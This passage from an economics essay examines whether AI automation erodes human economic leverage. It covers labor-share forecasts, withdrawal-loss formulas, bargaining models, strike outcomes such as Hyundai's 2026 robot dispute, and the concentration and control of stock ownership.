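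Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to fall toward zero. One reason is that minerals, natural beaches, historical artifacts and patented products will also stay scarce, and any of them could absorb the spending instead of labor. Mining makes up 1.2% of US GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP, so human performers do not start with an advantage.

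Spending on contests may also persist when goods are abundant. A company with ten times as much cybersecurity is no safer if attackers have ten times as much computing power, so it keeps buying. The same goes for armies, lawsuits and advertising. But in what Trammell considers a natural central case, contests take a constant share of spending, which keeps the labor share below 100% without pushing it to zero. Driving it to zero would require a contest such as a war that the biggest spender almost always wins.

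The argument about time is more damaging, because it applies to human-intrinsic goods themselves. A concert takes up an evening as well as costing money. As machine-made entertainment improves, people have better things to do with the evening and may turn down the concert even if it is free. They already spend more in total on movies than on live theater. Trammell thinks rich passengers who prefer driverless taxis would turn down a ride with a human driver even if it were free. The same argument applies to other limits, such as appetite, stamina and space at home.

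The labor share also depends on what new products are invented. Coca-Cola's original recipe fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth now because competitors invented hundreds of other drinks rather than making more and more of one. As Mongolians grew richer, they bought cars and smartphones, though an economist there in the year 1000 could have predicted that they would spend their extra income on songs once they had enough horses, cheese and yurts. Trammell also cites Joachim Hubmer's work on the United States, where richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. The labor share fell anyway, because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

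In an exchange with Imas, Trammell argues that predicting future spending from what billionaires buy today is like predicting an ordinary American's budget in 2026 from that of a rich person in medieval England. Imas agrees that AI will do more than make today's goods cheaper.

One weakness of the Coca-Cola comparison is that Coke is a single recipe, whereas people can invent new sports, rituals and kinds of performance, and AI could help them do it. Trammell concedes that people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch much stronger programs. For the labor share to last, a steady fraction of all spending must keep going to the human touch, whatever machines come to offer. Trammell's forecast depends on new machine-made goods arriving before people have had enough of the old ones. A thousand years of new products supports the forecast, but people made or helped to make nearly all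 of those products, so history doesn't test the case in which people's only advantage is being human. Even if the labor share survives, it could do so because of a few stars, while most people's wages shrink to almost nothing relative to the economy.

### Physical work and checking

Robots have lagged behind chatbots. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, accounts for this in Restrepo's equations by assuming that physical work takes far more compute to automate than cognitive work. In Bara's example, each kind of work receives half of all income, and reproducing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as an hour of cognitive work. With compute growing by about 22% a year, machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years, and the labor share drops from 100% to 50%. It stays there until year 92 and then goes to zero.

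Physical work that is hard to automate therefore only delays the fall in the labor share. For the share to stay positive forever, some essential physical task must be impossible to automate, or compute must stop growing. The length of the delay also depends on invented numbers. If compute doubled every year, the physical work would be automated after about 27 years instead of 92.

Checking what AI has done might be another lasting human role. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as compute gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. As AI takes on longer and more consequential tasks, it can do more work that people cannot afford to check. The amount people can verify then limits the value the economy gets from AI, and income moves to those who can vouch for a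 result and accept liability if it is wrong.

Catalini and colleagues think this role is unstable. Junior employees become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work means fewer future checkers. Senior experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them. Using AI to check AI can create false confidence if both systems miss the same errors.

Companies may also skip the checking, since they keep the profits from unverified AI while others bear much of the risk. The pay of human checkers would then greatly understate how much they are needed, as with the nannies in the earlier example. Checking can support a large labor share only if people remain better at it than machines and someone, probably courts, insurers or regulators, makes companies pay for it.

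### Does capital have to grow forever?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) replies to Trammell and Patel, who expect the vanishing labor share to bring extreme inequality. Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share but distinguishes a rise to 70% from a rise to 100%. Most estimates of σ are well below 1, and even if AI pushes it above 1, capital's share need not keep rising. Albrecht argues that capital's share approaches 100% only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything or if capital grows without bound.

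Perfect substitution alone does not eliminate the labor share, though. In Restrepo's equation, people still earn a wage even though compute can replace them perfectly. Their share of income vanishes because Q keeps growing. The dispute is therefore about whether capital accumulates forever.

Savers add to capital only while its return covers depreciation plus the return they require for waiting. Albrecht supposes that AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, and that savers want another 3%. New capital must then return 33% a year, however much capital already exists. Scarce land, energy or materials could push the return below that, in which case accumulation would stop and workers would keep a positive share of income. Thompson and colleagues add that computing may also become harder to expand. Microprocessors' performance per dollar improved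 by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013, although the parallel chips used for AI kept improving for longer.

This is a good objection to treating a labor share of zero as inevitable, though its point about obsolescence is less convincing than its point about scarce resources. Hardware becomes obsolete because next year's chips do more for the same money. The same savings therefore buy more compute, and in Restrepo's model more compute shrinks the labor share. Korinek and Suh's figures would also hold at Albrecht's depreciation rate. That rate would raise the required return from 14% to 34%, still below the 50% a year they assume capital returns in a fully automated economy. But the 50% is a guess, because nobody has observed such an economy.

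The labor share would thus fall to zero only if machines could do all essential work and the return on capital never fell too far. In Albrecht's alternative, one lasting shortage is enough to keep the labor share above zero. Even then, capital's share might level off at 70% or 80%, compared with roughly 40% now, and most of people's income would have to come from what they own or what the state pays them.

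## How much would be lost if people stopped working?

An economy that pays workers only 20% or 30% of its income might still lose nearly all its output if they stopped working. This withdrawal loss can exceed a group's share of income because a competitive employer pays each worker about what the last worker hired adds. In a town with fifty electricians, the first is needed to keep the power on, but all fifty earn roughly the value of what the fiftieth adds, which is a shorter wait for a new socket. If they all stopped working, the town would lose more than the value of their combined wages because it would also lose its power.

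### From the share to the loss

The size of this gap depends on σ, the measure of how easily machines can stand in for people. If σ is constant, output is

output = (a × K^r + b × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the quantity of machines, L is the quantity of labor, and a and b are fixed weights. When each input earns what its last unit adds, the share going to machines works out as

capital share = a × K^r ÷ output^r

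Now everyone stops working, so L is zero. If σ is above 1, r is positive and the labor term vanishes. What remains is (a × K^r)^(1/r), and dividing this by the original output gives the capital share raised to the power 1/r. Hence

withdrawal loss = 1 − (capital share)^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is below 1, r is negative, so the labor term grows without limit as L approaches zero, and output falls to zero. At σ = 1, the two inputs are multiplied together, so output without labor is also zero.

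| How easily machines replace people | Loss if the labor share is 60% | Loss if the labor share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 60% | 10% |
| σ = 2 | 84% | 19% |
| σ = 1.1 | almost 100% | 69% |
| σ = 1 or less | 100% | 100% |

The labor share equals the withdrawal loss, the fraction of output lost if people stopped working, only when machines are perfect substitutes for people. Otherwise, it understates how much the economy depends on people. The labor share can also stay the same while the withdrawal loss changes. For example, if the labor share stays at 10% while σ, the elasticity of substitution between people and machines, rises from 1 to 2, the withdrawal loss falls from 100% to 19%.

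Taken literally, the formula gives a withdrawal loss of 100% today, because most estimates of σ are below 1. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, points out that buildings, vehicles and most machine tools need people to use them, whereas firms buy industrial robots to do what workers did. As more capital resembles robots, σ should rise. In the fully automated economy that Restrepo describes, output is the sum of what compute and labor contribute, so the withdrawal loss equals the labor share.

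Workers' pay can rise even as the economy comes to depend on them less, so pay alone can make their position look better than it is. In the small economy that produces 100 and pays workers 60, with σ at 2, multiplying the machines by ten raises output to 348 and total pay to 112, an increase of 86%. Yet the withdrawal loss drops from 84% to 54%, because the machines alone could now produce 160. This combination is plausible, since AI lowers wages in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* only when σ is above about 3, which is outside the range of existing estimates.

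### One worker, half the workforce, everyone

No economy has ever lost all its workers at once, and smaller strikes reveal surprisingly little about what would happen if one did. With a labor share of 60%, the same production function gives these losses:

| Fraction of work withdrawn | Perfect substitutes | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 30% | 32% | 38% |
| 90% | 54% | 65% | 84% |
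| 100% | 60% | 84% | 100% |

The labor share predicts the loss from a small strike well, whatever σ is. If workers earn 60% of income and 1% of them stop, output falls by about 0.6%. The table's columns differ clearly only when most people have stopped working, and economists have no data on that case. Alfred Marshall warned more than a century ago, in a footnote to *Principles of Economics*, that ordinary demand and supply curves have no practical value far from equilibrium, and that this applies with even greater force to the demand for something used to make something else. The 100% in the table is better read as "nearly everything, for as long as no substitute is ready" than as a measurement.

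The function also treats workers as interchangeable. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas the table shows a loss of about a third. Both could be right, depending on which half stops. The remaining workers could cover the most urgent work if half of every trade stayed home, but not if the missing half included everyone who runs power stations and water plants.

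Oil is a well-documented case of an input whose share of spending understated its importance. According to NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, spending on oil was about 2% of output in 1970, 4.2% by 1974 and about 7.5% around 1980. The share had been low because oil was plentiful, and it rose when oil became scarce. A common shortcut estimates the damage from a shortage by multiplying the size of the shortage by the input's share of spending. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) also accounted for how hard it is to replace a critical input, which almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

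A small share of costs can even increase a group's bargaining power. Marshall used an imagined strike by plasterers to set out four conditions under which a group could raise its price sharply. First, plastering must be nearly essential to a house, with no good substitute at a moderate price. Second, buyers must want houses enough to pay more for them. Third, bricklayers and builders must have no other work to turn to, so that they accept less and leave more for the plasterers. Fourth, plastering must be a small part of the cost. If it makes up 2% of the price of a house, a 50% raise adds only 1%, which few buyers would notice. The same raise for a group that accounted for 60% of the cost would add 30% and drive buyers away.

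Marshall meant this to describe short periods. Given time, people outside the trade learn to plaster tolerably well, and buyers settle for less plaster. AI reduces workers' leverage mainly by supplying substitutes for them. A few technicians whose work no machine could do might therefore hold great leverage in an economy where the labor share was 2%, until someone automated their work too. Everyone else would benefit only if the technicians chose to use that leverage on their behalf.

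### A high share with little to withhold

The labor share can also be far too high as a measure of dependence. Trammell's essay for Forethought uses a simple function for the satisfaction a person gets from K units of machine-made goods and L units of concerts and other human-intrinsic goods:

u = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Each further unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before. Machine-made goods can supply at most 10 units of satisfaction and human performance at most 1, so people in this world can live well without performers. Each good's price is proportional to the satisfaction one more unit would add, so spending on the good is proportional to that satisfaction times its quantity.

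When L and K are both 1, performers receive 9% of all spending, and losing them would reduce total satisfaction by 9%. When K grows to 10 and L stays at 1, machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing. Performers' share of spending rises to about 99%, but losing them would now reduce satisfaction by only about 6%. Losing the machines, whose share of income is about 1%, would reduce satisfaction by 94%.

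The 6% is meaningful only within the example, because adding 100 to the function would shrink the loss to 0.6% without changing anyone's choices or any price. Losing every concert would be as bad as losing 72% of all machine-made goods, and adding 100 does not affect that comparison. Performers could therefore demand an enormous quantity of goods to end a strike, but nothing their audience valued at more than 0.63 units, about a sixteenth of the value the machines provide. If the audience values control over governments or data centers more highly than that, a concert strike will not win performers a say in them.

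This kind of leverage also works only on some people. In a version of the example with five units of machine-made goods and one of human performance per person, the average person spends about half their budget on performers. Anyone with less than 38% of the average budget spends nothing on them and would not notice a strike. The very rich spend about five-sixths of their budget on them. Performers would therefore have the most leverage over the owners of machines, the group that people without other power might want leverage over, but only as long as those owners still wanted human company.

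### Bargaining when one side has an alternative

So far workers have been paid what the last of them adds. Often they bargain instead, and then pay depends on what each side could do without the other. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in which the two sides choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. Suppose workers and owners together produce 100, workers alone produce nothing, and owners alone could produce d. If workers receive w, they gain w and the owners gain 100 − w − d. The product of the two gains is greatest when

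w = (100 − d) ÷ 2

Suppose owners and workers produce 100 together, and workers could produce nothing alone. Each side gets what it could have made alone, plus half of what cooperation adds. If owners could make 40 alone, workers get 30. If better machines let owners make 95 alone, workers get 2.5 for the same job, although joint output is still 100. Under this rule, pay tracks leverage closely, since it is always half of what would be lost if workers stopped working.

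A transfer would break that link. If the government took 27.5 from the owners and gave it to the workers, the workers would again have 30. They would live as well as they did before the machines improved, but a strike would now cost the owners 5 instead of 60. Total human income would be the same in both situations. The labor share would differ if statisticians recorded the 27.5 as a transfer and not as wages.

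Workers' bargaining power also depends on how long it would take to build their replacements. Suppose that owners could eventually make 95 a year without workers, but would produce nothing for the first two years. Ignoring interest and building costs, they would make 760 over ten years, compared with 1,000 if the workers stayed. Workers could then bargain for half the difference, which is 120, or 12 a year. With a five-year delay, they could get about 26 a year. Both figures assume a ten-year deal that binds the owners. If the two sides bargain again each year, pay falls to 2.5 a year once the replacements are running.

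Presidente's study shows why owners may hurry to automate. In the model, a firm pays for its plant before it hires, and workers can then threaten to leave the plant idle. Suppose the plant costs 60, output is 100 and bargaining power is equal. If the firm could resell the plant for the full 60, workers would get half of the remaining 40, which is 20. If it could recover only 30, workers would get 35, leaving the firm 65 to cover a plant that cost 60. Firms in this position can invest less in machines that need workers, or buy machines that don't.

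The data fit this account. Countries with higher union membership in 1994 added more robots per worker over the next two decades, and so did countries with higher labor shares. The link between labor-friendly institutions and robots was stronger in industries such as car making, where firms cannot easily recover the cost of their equipment. Presidente cautions that the data cover whole industries and do not prove that worker power caused the automation. Aging populations or cooperative managers might explain some of it, though Presidente controls for many such differences between countries. If worker power did cause the automation, a high labor share is a doubtful sign of lasting power, because it gives employers a reason to end their dependence on workers.

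The threat of automation may be enough to lower wages. In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) used US survey data and an index of how easily machines could do each job, and found that the threat lowered wages even where firms had not adopted the technology. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, as one would expect if workers there had more to lose in bargaining. Leduc and Liu (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a model of the business cycle, in which the threat grows in booms, when workers could otherwise demand raises. This helps explain why wages move less than employment does. These findings support using the labor share as an early warning, because pay can fall while an employer still needs every worker, if both sides know that it soon may not.

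### What strikes have won

Even if the economy would lose a lot without people's work, that helps them little if they cannot act on it, as the history of US strikes shows. Massenkoff and Wilmers (2024) found in *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions* that strikers gained 5% to 10% in wages before the 1980s and nothing afterwards. Participation in strikes fell by 90% between 1970 and 2000. In *Desperate measures*, Rosenfeld examined nearly every authorized US work stoppage between 1984 and 2002 and also found that strikes no longer raised pay, even in industries and regions where unions remained fairly well established.

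Employers still needed workers, but they could more easily outlast or replace the ones who went on strike. Some of those strikes may also have been defensive, and a strike that succeeds in preventing a pay cut appears in the data as no gain.

Workers can have leverage even when a strike causes little measured loss of output, as US teachers show. In *The Effects of Teacher Strikes on Compensation, Working Conditions, and Productivity*, Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg (2024) collected data on 745 US teacher strikes between 2007 and 2024. Five years after an average strike, annual pay and benefits were 6% ($7,629) higher and classes were slightly smaller. Students' test results hardly changed, except for a short-term drop in math after strikes of ten days or more, so the teachers' leverage probably did not come from lost learning. It may have come from parents, who lose childcare when schools close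 and who vote for the people who set school budgets. Neither lost output nor income share would measure that leverage.

Employers' alternatives also depend on the law. According to OnLabor's *Automation as Retaliation*, US courts have not directly ruled on whether an employer may permanently automate the jobs of people striking over pay. An employer may refuse to take strikers back for legitimate business reasons, but not in order to break a union. The article argues that courts should presume an unlawful purpose when automation begins after the strike has started. Such a rule would protect strikers from sudden replacement, but not from replacement the employer had been planning for years.

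Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, is such an employer. In June 2026 its South Korean union, with 39,668 members, voted by 92% to authorize a strike. The members wanted higher pay, a later retirement age and a veto over robots in the factories (Stan, 2026, *Hyundai robot strike*). They stopped work for a total of 60 hours over the summer, including the union's first full-day strike in ten years. Industry sources put the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales (The Korea Times, 2026, *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal*). Hyundai's own estimate was more than 1 trillion won (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*). These estimates work out to between 25 and 58 million won per member, or roughly $18,000 to $42,000. Lost sales overstate lost output, since Hyundai didn't use steel and parts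 on the cars it didn't build and can build some of those cars later, but losing a week and a half of shifts was still very expensive.

The union won a 4.1% increase in base pay, large bonuses and a promise to hire 500 technical workers by 2028, but it did not win the veto. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) describes only an agreement to discuss employment when the company launches new businesses. Members approved the package with 62% of the votes cast, according to 최's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (2026).

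Hyundai plans to deploy humanoid robots from 2028, first at its plant in the US state of Georgia, where a walkout in Korea cannot directly stop the line, and then at its other factories. The union had enough leverage to raise this year's pay but not enough to control the investment in robots, which could make its next strike easier for Hyundai to withstand. The raise will count toward Korea's labor share, but no income statistic will show that the union has no veto over that investment.

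## Who owns productive assets, and do the owners control them?

Hyundai's union has no veto over the robots because the company's board, which shareholders elect, makes the investment decisions. If companies stop needing human workers, people would have to look for another source of influence, and share ownership is an obvious one to consider first. How much influence shares give people depends on who owns them and what the owners can do with them.

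### Who holds the stock

The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* combine national balance sheets with a survey of families to estimate how much each part of the US population owns. They rank households by wealth. "Stock" here covers shares in listed and privately held corporations and in mutual funds, but not shares held by workplace pensions.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of household stock |
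|---|---|
| Top 1% | about 50% |
| Next 9% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 11.6% |
| Bottom half | 1.1% |

For the first quarter of 2026, the 11.6% comes from the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), and the 1.1% comes from the matching series for the bottom half. The top 10% held the remaining 87.3%. The split within the top 10% uses figures for the third quarter of 2025, when the top 1% held $28.3 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026), and the next 9% held $20.9 trillion, according to a companion series. By October 2026 the top 1% held more than half, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026).

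Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, reports that 56% of US families owned stock in 2025, counting funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. Only 19% held shares in individual companies, the form of ownership in which a family normally casts the shareholder votes itself. Half of those families held $30,000 or less, while the average holding was $524,300.

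*The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that the top 1% also hold 32.5% of all household wealth, the highest share since the Fed's records began in 1989, and that the bottom half hold 2.3%. The stock figures suggest that this record reflects a recent rise in the value of stock the rich already owned, rather than the rich buying up the economy during the AI boom. Most of the concentration in stock ownership happened before the boom. The share of stock belonging to the 40% of households just above the middle fell from a peak of 21.2% in 2002 to 11.0% by 2019, and has since stayed between 11% and 12.5%.

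A rough calculation shows how much rising stock prices alone can increase the top 1%'s share of wealth. Stocks made up a record 33% of household-sector wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Suppose household wealth is 100, of which 33 is stock. The top 1% own half the stock, or 16.5, and 16 of everything else, which gives them 32.5% of the total. If stock prices double and nothing else changes, total wealth rises to 133 and the top 1% own 49 of it, or about 37%.

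Wealth is also becoming more concentrated within the top 1%. Since 2019, the wealth of the top 0.1%, who average more than $200 million each, has more than doubled, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown 68% (Osmonbekov 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*).

By contrast, real median family income rose 7% between the 2022 and 2025 surveys while the mean fell 6%, which the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) interprets as a slight decrease in income inequality. But the economist Mark Zandi estimates, according to CBS News, that the top 10% of earners accounted for nearly half of US consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. Most people therefore already have less power to boycott than their share of the population would suggest.

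Wealth is even more concentrated worldwide. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* found that the richest 10% of people own 75% of the world's wealth and the bottom half own 2% (summarized in the Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*). The top 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the bottom half, or about 6%, up from almost 4% in 1995. Their wealth averages nearly €1 billion each, compared with about €6,500 in the bottom half, according to Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025).

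### Pensions, foreigners, governments and foundations

Pensions spread ownership more widely than the stock figures suggest, but what members get depends on the type of pension. A traditional, or defined-benefit, pension entitles them to a fixed income in retirement. The wealthiest 1% of families hold 6.6% of these entitlements, compared with half of all stock. Families between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of wealth hold 5.0% (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements*, 2026), and the top 0.1% hold 1.6% (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026).

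But if AI made the fund's shares ten times as valuable, the promised pension would stay the same. The employer or the taxpayer bears most of the investment risk and would keep most of the gain, so members are closer to creditors than to owners. Members of a defined-contribution plan, such as an American 401(k), get the gain themselves. These accounts are more concentrated. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026) shows that the same families between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles hold 10.6% of them.

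Household figures are also a poor guide to who owns a particular country's companies. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, estimated in 2020 that foreigners owned about 40% of US corporate stock, counting the US subsidiaries of foreign companies, and that US retirement plans owned about 30%. Foreign owners are still people, or institutions that belong to people, but whether dividends go abroad matters a lot to citizens who hope to live on them.

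The 2022 World Inequality Report found that most governments in rich countries had debts about as large as their assets, so their net wealth was close to zero or negative. Norway is an exception. Its oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares.

Foundations are a small category, but they are hard to classify because nobody owns them. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the new company's shares and the right to appoint the whole board. The Federal Reserve's *Balance Sheet of Households and Nonprofit Organizations* (2026) combines foundations with households, so a reader could mistake a foundation's stake in an AI company for household wealth.

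### Why homes belong in a separate column

That balance sheet listed $202.8 trillion of assets in the third quarter of 2025, of which $61.6 trillion were nonfinancial, mostly real estate. Counting homes makes wealth look more evenly spread than ownership of the economy is, because middle-income families tend to hold their wealth in a house and rich families in stocks.

Trammell and Patel note that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and argue that a cheap house is an unusually bad asset to own when automation accelerates. It plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. Much of its price reflects the building itself or its closeness to other people, and they expect both to matter less. A house is also a poor way to own land, since the median US house costs $411,000, enough to buy over 400 acres of Montana pasture.

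They may be too pessimistic about land near cities or power plants, which AI companies could one day want. But the case for separating homes when measuring leverage doesn't depend on their future price. A family that refuses to let anyone use its house doesn't disrupt a data center. Homeowners have nearly complete control over their homes, which gives them security and privacy but almost no influence over production.

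### A total that cannot fall

In the small economy, households own 300 of the 400 in productive assets. Suppose that foreigners own 50, the government 40 and foundations 10. If a company buys a data center, its shareholders own the data center through the company. If one company buys another, the owners of the first own both. However often assets change hands, people and their institutions still own all 400.

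The law so far recognizes only people and organizations as owners, so the total human share stays near 100% by definition. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay objects that AIs will end up owning the capital and that the human share will fall to roughly zero. Even if AI systems gained that much practical control, ownership statistics could not show it unless AI systems could also hold legal title.

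The household ownership share changes for reasons that have little to do with AI. It falls when a government nationalizes a railway and rises when the government sells it again. Because a loss of human power cannot lower this share, it is useless as a warning of that loss. Only the distribution of ownership among people can tell us anything about human power, so forecasts of that distribution matter more.

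### How full automation could concentrate ownership

Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can do all the work, wealth will concentrate almost without limit unless governments intervene. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. If all income came from capital and every kind of asset earned the same return, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now.

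They expect a worse result because stocks should gain more than houses. They put the Gini coefficient for stock ownership at 0.9 or more, based on a 2023 split in which the top 10% held 93% of stock and the next 40% held 6%. The Federal Reserve's current series puts the next 40%'s share at about 12% in 2023. An error that the Fed corrected in March 2024 may explain the difference. The shares in the table above give a Gini of at least 0.87, which hardly changes the argument. For comparison, the highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

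If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level, which Trammell and Patel suggest would be 0.95. They think it would keep rising, however, because rich people tend to save more of their income. If two families live entirely on a 10% return from equal fortunes, and one reinvests 80% of that return while the other reinvests 40%, their fortunes grow by 8% and 4% a year. After 50 years, the first family is between six and seven times as rich as the second. If the return were 50%, as it might be in a fully automated economy, their fortunes would grow by 40% and 20% a year, and after 50 years the first family would be more than 2,000 times as rich.

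Today, wages limit the effect of such gaps. People without capital can work and save, and when the rich accumulate more machines, the return on each machine falls and wages rise. Full automation would remove both corrections. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment and methods that make underused workers more productive. Young people would have no wages to save, so they would depend on what their parents passed on. If an heir spent the family fortune, neither the heir nor the heir's children could rebuild it by working.

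Unequal returns would add to this. Large investors can afford better managers and spread the fixed costs of investigating a company. Piketty found that the largest US university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Large investors can also buy into young companies that are closed to ordinary savers. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently, mainly because companies increasingly rely on technology whose value outsiders cannot easily judge. If wealth became very concentrated, companies would have even less reason to list their shares, since listing would only give them access to the small amount of capital held by everyone else.

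New companies have so far also created fortunes for founders and early employees who did not start out rich. If AI systems take over the founding of companies, people will be able to make fortunes from new companies only by investing in them.

### How strong is the case?

The evidence for the claim about private firms is mixed. Bricker, Moore and Volz (2025), in *Rates of return on private and public businesses*, used three decades of Fed survey data and found that public companies generally earned higher returns than private ones, except in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. An index fund has therefore generally been a better investment than the average private business. But Trammell and Patel are concerned with a few fast-growing companies at the top, while the average private business might be a dental practice or a car dealership. Their argument depends on the best private investments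 staying closed to small savers. They concede that AI could open these investments to small savers by making it cheaper to value know-how and to pool small savings, and that listed companies such as Microsoft already give shareholders a stake in private ones such as OpenAI.

They also point out that the developers of new technologies have often captured only a small part of the gains. Most of the growth that railroads made possible went to people who shipped goods. If AI follows that pattern, shares in a broad index of companies may be worth more than shares in AI laboratories, and the 56% of families with some stock would share in the gains, though very unequally.

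Albrecht's objection to a vanishing labor share matters here because wages slow the concentration of ownership. If workers kept 20% or 30% of income, a family with no assets could still save, but that alone would not spread ownership. The mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928, and later economists proved for a simple case, that if some households are permanently more patient than others, the most patient ones eventually own all the capital while the rest live on wages. Albrecht acknowledges that treating inequality as the split between labor and capital is a big simplification. Even if capital's share stopped at 70%, a few families could end up with nearly all of it.

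The sharpest disagreement is over the remedy. Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries because machines that need no local workers can move almost anywhere. Albrecht replies that such a tax hurts workers as long as production still needs them. If savers insist on keeping 3% a year and the government takes 40% of the return, capital must earn 5% before tax. Firms then stop adding machines sooner, so each worker has fewer machines to work with and wages fall. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but think it is still worth adopting. Both positions can be right at different times, because the tax does the most damage while wages still matter but has few good substitutes after that. Workers who would need the tax later therefore have reason to oppose it now, which makes it difficult to time.

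On balance, the direction of the forecast is more convincing than its extremes. When nobody has wages, small but lasting differences in saving are enough to concentrate wealth. The extreme outcomes also require this process to run for a century without wars, divorces, taxes, donations or heirs who squander their inheritance, and nobody has observed an economy like the one the forecast describes.

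### Owning without deciding

All these figures describe who is entitled to an asset or its income. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means showed that those owners could have little control over how the asset was run. They classified 44% of the 200 largest US companies outside finance, with 58% of the group's assets, as controlled by their managers. These companies had so many small shareholders that none could challenge the managers. For example, the largest shareholder of the telephone company AT&T owned less than 1% of it.

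Shareholders elect the board and vote on mergers and some other major decisions, but managers decide whether to open a plant or buy robots. Managers may increasingly leave those choices to AI systems. Since Berle and Means wrote, hostile takeovers, activist investors and pay in company stock have given managers stronger reasons to please shareholders. These pressures mostly push managers to raise the share price, so they would not help a shareholder who wanted the company to keep its human staff even if profits fell, unless enough other shareholders voted the same way.

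The number of votes a shareholder needs for control depends on how the other shares are distributed. Suppose a company has three shareholders with 49%, 49% and 2%, and decisions need more than half the votes. No shareholder can win alone, but any two can win together, so the 2% holder has as much voting power as either of the others. If there are only two shareholders, with 51% and 49%, the 49% holder has no voting power because the other can always outvote them.

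The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring this by asking how often a shareholder's vote would decide the outcome if all the others voted at random:

| Shareholdings | Votes needed | How often each holder's vote decides |
|---|---|---|
| 49%, 49%, 2% | more than half | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| 51%, 49% | more than half | 100%, 0% |
| 51%, 49% | two-thirds | 50%, 50% |
| 10%, and 900 holders of 0.1% | more than half | 99.9% for the largest, about 0.01% for each of the rest |

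In the last row, the largest shareholder has 100 times as many shares as each of the others but is about 10,000 times as likely to decide a vote. When the small holders vote independently, their votes mostly cancel out, leaving a margin narrow enough for the largest shareholder's 10% to overturn. If they organized, they would have 90% of the votes and the largest shareholder would have no say.

A shareholder can also lose power without any change in what they own. If the 2% holder in the first row sells to one of the 49% holders, the other 49% holder still owns the same share and receives 49% of the dividends, but can no longer win a vote. Ownership statistics would show a small transfer between the other two shareholders. Similarly, a population that owned 49% of the shares in an automated economy could have anything from a decisive say to none, depending on how the other 51% voted.

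### Control with a small stake

Companies can also give some shares more votes than others. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes with just over one-eleventh of the shares. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through ten-vote shares. Google's parent, Alphabet, also has a class of shares with no votes, and the social media company Snap sold only non-voting shares when it went public in 2017. People who own non-voting shares can collect dividends but have no vote on how the company is run.

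Chains of companies have a similar effect. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of another controls both but is entitled to only 26% of the second one's profits. If the second company owns 51% of a third, the same person controls that too but is entitled to only 13% of its profits. Some Hyundai companies have owned shares in a loop. As of 2025, the parts maker Hyundai Mobis owned about a fifth of Hyundai Motor, which owned about a third of the carmaker Kia, which owned more than a sixth of Mobis. The founding Chung family has directed the whole group with small direct stakes. So the union that wanted a veto over robots would have gained little control by buying some Hyundai shares.

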